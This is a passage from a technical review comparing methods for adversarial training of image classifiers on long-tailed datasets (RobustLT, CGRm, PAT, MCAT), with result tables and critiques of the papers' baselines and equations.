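| REAT | +1.5 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| AT-BSL | +0.7 | +4.6 | +1.1 |
| TAET | +1.6 | +4.9 | +1.3 |

The baselines at a ratio of 10 look too low. AT-BSL's tail accuracy was 25.3% at a ratio of 5 and 16.5% at 50, which suggests 22% or 23% at 10, but the reported figure was 18.8%. Evaluating the baselines at a different checkpoint or with a stronger attack would produce this pattern. The gains of one to two points at the other ratios are probably a better guide to the method's effect on this dataset.

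### Budget methods made for balanced data

Earlier methods also varied the training budget, but to deal with differences that exist even when classes have equal numbers of images. CFA, short for class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training, sets the budget from a class's current robust accuracy $r_c$. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* gives its formula as

$$\epsilon_c=(\lambda_1+r_c)\,\epsilon ,$$

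where $\lambda_1$ is a setting. On long-tailed data, this works in the opposite direction to RobustLT. With $\lambda_1=0.5$, a common class with 80% robust accuracy would train at 10.4/255 and a rare class with 1% at 4.1/255.

DAFA (distance-aware fair adversarial training) also adapts training class by class. UDR uses the Wasserstein distance to limit perturbations across the distribution of images as a whole. *Taming the Long Tail* added CFA, DAFA and UDR separately to AT-BSL on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50. Tail accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 28.6% to 29.8% with UDR and to 30.3% with either CFA or DAFA, while RobustLT reached 36.0%. On CIFAR-100-LT, RobustLT led the best of the three by only 0.9 points.

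*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* reran the methods, adding each to plain adversarial training on a ResNet, and got less favourable results. Each cell gives robust accuracy over all classes and over the smallest 80% of classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | Tiny-ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 26.28 / 13.19 | 15.40 / 13.34 | 9.16 / 7.25 |
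| With UDR | 29.71 / 16.94 | 15.72 / 13.86 | 12.17 / 9.64 |
| With CFA | 29.76 / 16.31 | 17.58 / 15.54 | 11.96 / 9.55 |
| With DAFA | 30.51 / 21.26 | 16.78 / 15.55 | 12.22 / 10.35 |
| With RobustLT | 30.88 / 18.60 | 17.73 / 16.01 | 12.26 / 10.08 |

RobustLT had the highest overall accuracy on all three datasets, though by very small margins. DAFA did better on the tail classes of two of them, and on CIFAR-10-LT DAFA had a clean accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 56.7% for RobustLT. Balanced softmax with unchanged budgets beat all four methods on every robustness figure in the table, so class-specific budgets are more useful as an addition to balanced softmax than as a replacement for it.

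The perturbation budget can also depend on the state of training. In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjust the perturbation through a constraint on the adversarial loss, and they report that this reduces robust overfitting.

### Network size and tuning

RobustLT helped much less on networks other than WideResNet. These are the AT-BSL results of *Taming the Long Tail* on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, under PGD-20:

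| Network | All, without → with | Tail, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 38.38 → 38.86 | 31.50 → 32.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.01 → 39.65 | 33.01 → 34.07 |
| DeiT-S, a pretrained transformer | 33.46 → 34.21 | 27.95 → 28.66 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37.98 → 42.11 | 28.60 → 35.98 |

The paper concludes that the method suits larger models, but WideResNet may have had more robustness to recover because it overfitted more. Without RobustLT, it was less robust than ResNet-18, especially on tail classes, although larger networks usually do better in adversarial training. The two networks also used different augmentation, AutoAugment for WideResNet and RandAugment for ResNet-18, so the comparison is less direct.

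The paper varied $\alpha$, which controls the class budgets, and $\beta$, which controls the length of the warm-up, together to separate their effects. With AT-BSL on WideResNet, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.8 improved both clean and robust accuracy. Raising it further kept clean accuracy high but reduced robustness. Increasing $\alpha$ improved robustness up to a point but sometimes lowered clean accuracy. Using both changes gave the best results.

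The best settings varied by dataset and base method. On CIFAR-10-LT, $\alpha$ was always 0.3 and $\beta$ was 0.8, or 1.0 with TAET. On CIFAR-100-LT, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $\beta$ was 0.6. On Tiny-ImageNet-LT, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 and $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.8. The recommended procedure is to fix $\alpha$ at 0.5, choose the $\beta$ with the best robust accuracy, and then choose $\alpha$ for the desired balance between clean and robust accuracy. Each trial is a full adversarial training run, and comparing trials, like choosing a checkpoint, requires images held out from training.

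## Soft labels, confusion patterns and feature geometry, 2026

Balanced softmax and RobustLT set how much help a class gets based on its number of training images. Three methods from 2026 use other information. Posterior-driven Adversarial Training (PAT) estimates how ambiguous each image is, Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing (CGRm) records which classes the network mistakes for which others under attack, and Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training (MCAT) measures where attacked images lie among the network's features. In CGRm's ablation, the most informative of the three, feedback from observed errors helped rare classes, but removing the correction for class counts did more damage than removing any one part of the feedback.

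### Why class counts can mislead

Class counts are an incomplete guide to which classes need help in CIFAR-10-LT. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides the classes of balanced CIFAR-10 into five easy ones (aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships and trucks) and five hard ones (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs). In the usual long-tailed version, the easy classes are the two most common and the three rarest, with all the hard ones in between. A correction based on class size therefore gives the most help to three classes that would be fairly robust with enough data. Those classes do lack images, so counts are still useful, but they don't reflect the difficulty of the classes in the middle.

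### Labels that allow for doubt

*Posterior Mismatch Matters*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes the problem to the labels. A "hard" label gives one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The true class probabilities for an image, called its posterior, may be split among several classes. A small, blurred photograph might be a truck with probability 0.7, a car with 0.25 and a ship with 0.05. The paper uses the term "posterior mismatch" for the difference between the posterior and the hard label.

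With soft labels $q_k$ and predicted probabilities $p_k$, the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k .$$

The loss is lowest when the predictions equal the labels, so training stops raising the truck probability for this photograph once it reaches 0.7. As in distillation, this reduces the pressure on the network to memorise the image.

PAT trains a surrogate model to estimate the posterior, then uses the estimates as soft labels in adversarial training. Cho and colleagues also used soft labels, but took them from a balanced teacher chosen for its robustness on rare classes.

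According to PAT's theory, hard labels bias the estimate of class frequencies and widen the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. A more accurate posterior tightens the bounds on both errors.

The second effect is probably more important on the standard datasets. Label counts already give an unbiased estimate of how often each class occurs. If the 14,000 images were drawn at random and 100 of them were trucks, the truck count would have a standard error of about 10%. An error of that size would change balanced softmax's correction between aeroplanes and trucks by only about 0.1, out of a total of 3.91.

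### Flatter loss surfaces

PAT's other component perturbs the network's weights during training, as AWP does. With $\theta$ for the weights and $v$ for their perturbation, AWP solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|\le\gamma\|\theta\|}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The setting $\gamma$ limits the weight perturbation relative to the size of the weights. Training then favours a flat region of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) justifies this with a bound in which the gap between training and test robustness depends on how much such changes can raise the error. In PAT, a flat surface also makes the network less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated posterior.

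Flatness alone does little for the rarest classes. In the tests of Cho and colleagues, AWP left the truck class with almost no robustness. *From Perturbation Correction to Geometry-Aware Sampling* (2026) gives a reason, based on ordinary long-tailed training. A flatness bound for the imbalanced training mix guarantees little about performance on a balanced test set. The uncertainty for each class also shrinks only with the square root of its number of images, so it is about 3.7 times as large for the truck class, with 100 images, as for a class of average size.

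PAT's abstract reports consistent gains, with the largest in the worst-performing class, but gives no figures. Separating the effects of soft labels and weight perturbation would require testing each without the other. CGRm's results, below, offer indirect evidence on weight perturbation.

### Tracking directed errors

A robust confusion matrix counts how often a model assigns attacked images of each class to every other class. *GF-Score* (2026), a method for evaluating class-level robustness, cites 2025 work by Jin and colleagues that penalised the matrix's spectral norm, a single number for its overall size, during training. CGRm instead uses individual entries, on the grounds that attacks tend to push images of rare classes into particular common classes.

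Training proceeds as follows:

1. Attack each batch using RobustLT's class-specific budgets.
2. Update the network with balanced softmax on the clean images, a penalty on differences between clean and attacked predictions, and a margin between selected pairs of classes.
3. Every ten epochs, attack a subset of the training data. Record each class's robust accuracy, its confusions and the average features of its attacked images.
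4. Use these records to update the class weights and the strength of each pair's margin.

With TRADES as the base method, the loss for an image $x$ of class $y$ and its attacked version $x'$ is

$$\ell_{\text{bal}}(x,y) + w_y\beta_y\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) + \lambda_m w_y\sum_{j\neq y}G_{yj}\,\big[m-z'_y+z'_j\big]_+ .$$

Here $\ell_{\text{bal}}$ is balanced softmax, $w_y$ and $\beta_y$ are class weights, $z'$ are the attacked image's scores, and $G_{yj}$ is the strength of the margin between the true class $y$ and a rival class $j$. The bracket is zero when the true class's score exceeds the rival's by at least $m$.

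### A three-class example

Suppose the monitoring attack gives these invented results, in per cent of each class's images:

| True class | Predicted aeroplane | Predicted car | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Car | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Truck | 30 | 50 | 20 |

For each class, CGRm first adds the error rate to the amount by which the class's robust accuracy falls below the average of 50%. For trucks, this gives 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. CGRm then divides each class's sum by the average sum across classes, 0.6, to get the feedback score $s_c$. If we ignore the smoothing between updates and the caps on extreme values, the class weight is $w_c=(1+s_c)/2$.

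| Class | Error rate plus shortfall | Score $s_c$ | Weight $w_c$ | Weight on the consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Car | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Truck | 1.10 | 1.83 | 1.42 | 2.01 |

The last column is the square of the weight. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing* describes $w_c$ and $\beta_c$ as independent factors, but in its formulas $\beta_c$ equals $w_c$ times a constant unless a cap applies. The error rate and the shortfall aren't independent either, because both follow from the class's robust accuracy.

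The pair strengths contain the directional information. Each is a product of three numbers:

$$\hat G_{ij} = P_{ij}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_j}{n_{\max}}}\;\frac{1}{\text{distance}_{ij}} .$$

$P_{ij}$ is the share of attacked images of class $i$ that the network assigns to class $j$. The square root favours common rivals, and the last factor favours rivals whose average features are close. With class sizes from CIFAR-10-LT and invented distances, the calculation gives:

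| Error | Share | Size factor | Distance | Product | Scaled to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to car | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.73 |
| Truck to aeroplane | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Car to aeroplane | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Aeroplane to car | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Car to truck | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Aeroplane to truck | 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

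For an attacked truck image that violates both margins, training now lowers the car score 2.7 times as strongly as the aeroplane score. Balanced softmax, which uses class counts, reverses this order. It requires a larger extra margin over aeroplane (3.91) than over car (3.48) because aeroplanes are more common. When there are more classes, CGRm keeps only the three strongest rival classes for each class.

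### CGRm under AutoAttack

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNet-28-10, first over all classes and then over the smallest 80% of classes. The imbalance ratio is 50 for CIFAR-10-LT and 10 for the other datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | Tiny-ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | 29.64 / 22.59 | 17.34 / 16.56 | 13.30 / 11.96 |
| RoBal | 32.29 / 24.53 | 17.99 / 17.66 | 12.06 / 11.29 |
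| Plain adversarial training | 28.90 / 15.48 | 17.42 / 15.53 | 12.74 / 10.18 |
| Plain, with RobustLT | 29.97 / 17.75 | 16.91 / 15.54 | 13.21 / 10.96 |
| Plain, with CGRm | 33.01 / 25.09 | 17.25 / 17.03 | 13.45 / 12.29 |
| AWP | 29.15 / 14.78 | 20.67 / 18.01 | 11.23 / 8.34 |
| AWP, with RobustLT | 35.01 / 24.70 | 21.50 / 19.23 | 15.46 / 12.15 |
| AWP, with CGRm | 37.37 / 30.55 | 22.02 / 21.83 | 16.24 / 14.90 |

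CGRm far outperformed RobustLT on rare classes, but that gap doesn't isolate the effect of confusion feedback, because CGRm also uses RobustLT's budgets and balanced softmax. Comparing CGRm with balanced softmax and RoBal is more informative. When added to plain adversarial training, CGRm beat RoBal by less than a point on CIFAR-10-LT and trailed it on CIFAR-100-LT.

The best results come from combining CGRm with AWP. On CIFAR-10-LT, AWP alone changed overall accuracy by only 0.3 points and slightly lowered tail accuracy. Adding it to CGRm raised overall accuracy by 4.4 points and tail accuracy by 5.5. Weight perturbation therefore seems to help rare classes once something else corrects the imbalance, which supports PAT's decision to combine it with another remedy. The comparison doesn't include AWP with balanced softmax alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on CGRm's feedback.

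The paper's results under PGD-20 look less reliable. Plain adversarial training with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10-LT scored 26.9% under PGD-20 but 28.9% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The two tables probably describe different training runs or checkpoints. AWP with RobustLT also scored 27.1% on tail classes with one ResNet and 18.1% with a closely related one, so individual comparisons may be unstable.

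### Does the direction of errors matter?

The ablation used TRADES as the base method on CIFAR-10-LT, with a ResNet and PGD-20. The last column gives the average for aeroplanes and cars, calculated from the overall and tail figures.

| Version | Clean, all | PGD-20, all | PGD-20, tail | PGD-20, two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CGRm | 68.29 | 34.92 | 27.06 | 66.4 |
| Without balanced softmax | 56.10 | 32.38 | 20.49 | 79.9 |
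| Without class weights $w$ | 68.27 | 34.78 | 25.04 | 73.7 |
| Without coefficients $\beta$ | 67.78 | 34.47 | 24.96 | 72.5 |
| Without pair margins | 67.92 | 35.41 | 24.61 | 78.6 |
| Balanced softmax, no feedback | 64.60 | 32.96 | 22.31 | 75.6 |

The three feedback components together added 4.8 points on the tail and 2.0 overall, so observed errors contain useful information that class counts miss. But removing balanced softmax, which uses class counts, lowered performance on the tail by 6.6 points and clean accuracy by 12.2, so the evidence favours using errors in addition to counts.

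Removing $w$ and removing $\beta$ had nearly the same effect, as expected from the formulas, because each removal mainly replaces a squared weight with an unsquared one.

The pair margins raised tail accuracy by 2.5 points but lowered accuracy on aeroplanes and cars by about 12 points and overall accuracy by half a point. These changes may have little to do with the direction of errors. The size factor makes the margins strongest against common rivals, so they could act as a second frequency correction. A control with pair strengths set by class size alone would test this, and another could keep the strengths but assign them to random pairs. The ablation includes neither control, so it supports adding the margins to help rare classes but doesn't confirm the reason given for them.

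### Features that stay near their class

MCAT starts from a different diagnosis. Just before its final layer, a network turns each image into a list of features, 512 numbers in MCAT's CIFAR experiments. The features of truck images should lie close to a manifold, a much simpler shape within this 512-dimensional space. Similarly, places on Earth lie on a surface that two coordinates can describe, although space has three dimensions.

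*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training* argues that attacks on rare classes often push features far from the class's manifold, into regions with little data. The paper calls this off-manifold drift. Training on these attacks then shapes the decision boundary in places that matter little for real images.

To measure the drift, MCAT trains a small generator network $G_y$ for each class, which turns random codes $z$ into features typical of that class. The distance of a feature vector $u$ from the manifold is then

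$$d_y(u)=\min_z\|u-G_y(z)\|^2 ,$$

which the method approximates with a few gradient steps on $z$. It freezes the generators and trains the classifier with

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,d_y(\phi(x+\delta))\big)\Big]+\beta R_{\text{geom}} ,$$

where $\phi$ gives an image's features and $R_{\text{geom}}$ is a second penalty, explained below. The attack still has the full pixel budget, but perturbations that take the features far from the manifold now score lower.

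The printed equations have two problems. First, the generators minimise the average of $\|G_y(z)-\phi(x)\|^2$ over randomly paired codes and images, so the best solution ignores $z$ and always outputs the class's average features, which reduces the manifold to a single point. Second, the minus sign before $\lambda$ is right for the attack but wrong for the network update, because minimising the whole expression pushes attacked features away from the manifold. The code may differ on both points.

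### Equal angles between classes

MCAT's second penalty pushes the final layer's weight vectors towards a simplex equiangular tight frame, an arrangement in which all vectors have the same length and every pair forms the same, largest possible angle. The angle is 120° for three classes, about 96° for ten and just over 90° for 100. The penalty is the squared difference between the vectors' inner products and those of this arrangement. In 2021, SRAT had already tried to separate the features of different classes.

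MCAT's first theorem states that a large enough minimum angle makes every prediction robust. This can't be right. An image whose features lie halfway between two weight vectors gets the same score for both classes, so a tiny change can decide the prediction at any angle. A corollary in the same paper does hold:

$$r(x)\ge\frac{\gamma(x)}{2L},$$

where $r(x)$ is the perturbation size that an image can withstand, $\gamma(x)$ is the lead of its highest score over the next, and $L$ limits how fast the features can change. Wide angles help only if the features also align with the right weight vectors.

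The proof of the second theorem doesn't establish the claimed result, that MCAT's objective bounds the ordinary robust risk up to an error that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. The proof adds the distance penalty, whereas the training objective subtracts it. It also treats off-manifold attacks as negligible because real images seldom lie off the manifold, but robust risk counts the worst perturbation within the budget, however unusual the resulting features are.

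### MCAT's results

These results are for CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, averaged over three runs. Balanced robustness is measured under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean | Balanced robustness | AutoAttack, tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 56.10 | 17.30 | 12.10 |
| With manifold constraint | 56.30 | 19.40 | 15.80 |
| With equal-angle penalty | 56.50 | 21.80 | 14.90 |
| Full MCAT | 62.30 | 27.40 | 20.00 |
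| AT-BSL | 59.90 | 22.80 | 15.50 |

The ablation fits the diagnosis in one respect, because the manifold constraint helped the tail more and the equal-angle penalty helped the average more. The clean accuracies are harder to explain, since each component alone added less than half a point but the two together added 6.2 points. Another setting may have changed in the full version.

The absolute figures are doubtful too. AT-BSL's balanced robustness of 22.8% at an imbalance ratio of 100 is well above the roughly 16% that Yue and colleagues and Cho and colleagues measured with the same type of network at a ratio of 10, where the task is easier. MCAT's overall accuracy under AutoAttack at a ratio of 100 is 34.6% in one table, 31.5% in another and up to 37.6% in a third. An independent rerun should therefore check MCAT's 4.6-point lead over AT-BSL in balanced robustness.

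MCAT's settings also specify drawing every class equally often. If the AT-BSL baseline was trained this way too, it corrected for class frequency twice, which Ren and colleagues found could overcorrect.

### Comparison with augmented AT-BSL

Neither CGRm's nor MCAT's experiments mention data augmentation for the balanced softmax baseline, although Yue and colleagues had shown in 2024 that it adds several points on CIFAR-10-LT. A comparison has to draw on separate experiments. These are AutoAttack results for WideResNets on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50:

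| Method | Source of the result | All classes | Smallest 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-BSL with AutoAugment | Yue and colleagues | 37.15 | – |
| AT-BSL with AutoAugment | *Taming the Long Tail* | 34.57 | 24.8 |
| AT-BSL with AutoAugment and RobustLT | *Taming the Long Tail* | 37.49 | 30.7 |
| AWP with CGRm | *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing* | 37.37 | 30.55 |

CGRm with AWP matches the combination in *Taming the Long Tail*, which uses no confusion feedback. On CIFAR-100-LT, it reaches 22.0%, only slightly above the 21.4% that Yue and colleagues got from AT-BSL with AutoAugment. Simpler methods therefore reach about the same overall robustness. This doesn't show that CGRm is redundant, since augmentation might improve it further.

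### Estimates from a hundred images

A class count is known exactly, but each of the three methods also relies on quantities that it has to estimate:

| Method | Quantity estimated | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| PAT | Class probabilities of each image | Soft labels |
| CGRm | Robust accuracy, confusions and average features of each class | Class weights and pair margins |
| MCAT | Distance of attacked features from the class's manifold | Choice of perturbation |

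Random error is manageable for CGRm if it monitors all 100 trucks. A robust accuracy of 20% then has a standard error of four points. In the three-class example, the difference between the shares of trucks misclassified as cars and as aeroplanes would be 20 points, with a standard error of about nine. With only ten trucks, that standard error would be 28 points, and the estimates could easily rank the two classes in the wrong order. CGRm smooths its estimates over successive updates and caps the weights, but smoothing can't remove errors that come from using the same few images each time.

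Bias is a more serious concern, because the monitored images come from the training data. If the network also trains on them, robust overfitting can make it look robust on trucks while its robustness on new trucks falls, as AT-BSL's did in Cho and colleagues' runs. CGRm's feedback could then lower the weight on trucks during the decline. Monitoring held-out images instead would avoid this but leave even fewer trucks for training.

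PAT's surrogate faces a similar problem, since a model that memorises 100 truck images will give them almost the same hard labels it was meant to replace. MCAT has the greatest need for data, because each generator has about 1.7 million parameters and the rarest class of CIFAR-100-LT has only five images at an imbalance ratio of 100. The MCAT paper argues that features are simpler than pixels and reports that the generators' reconstruction error stays stable during training, even for rare classes. But a generator can reproduce five known images accurately without capturing the other forms the class can take.
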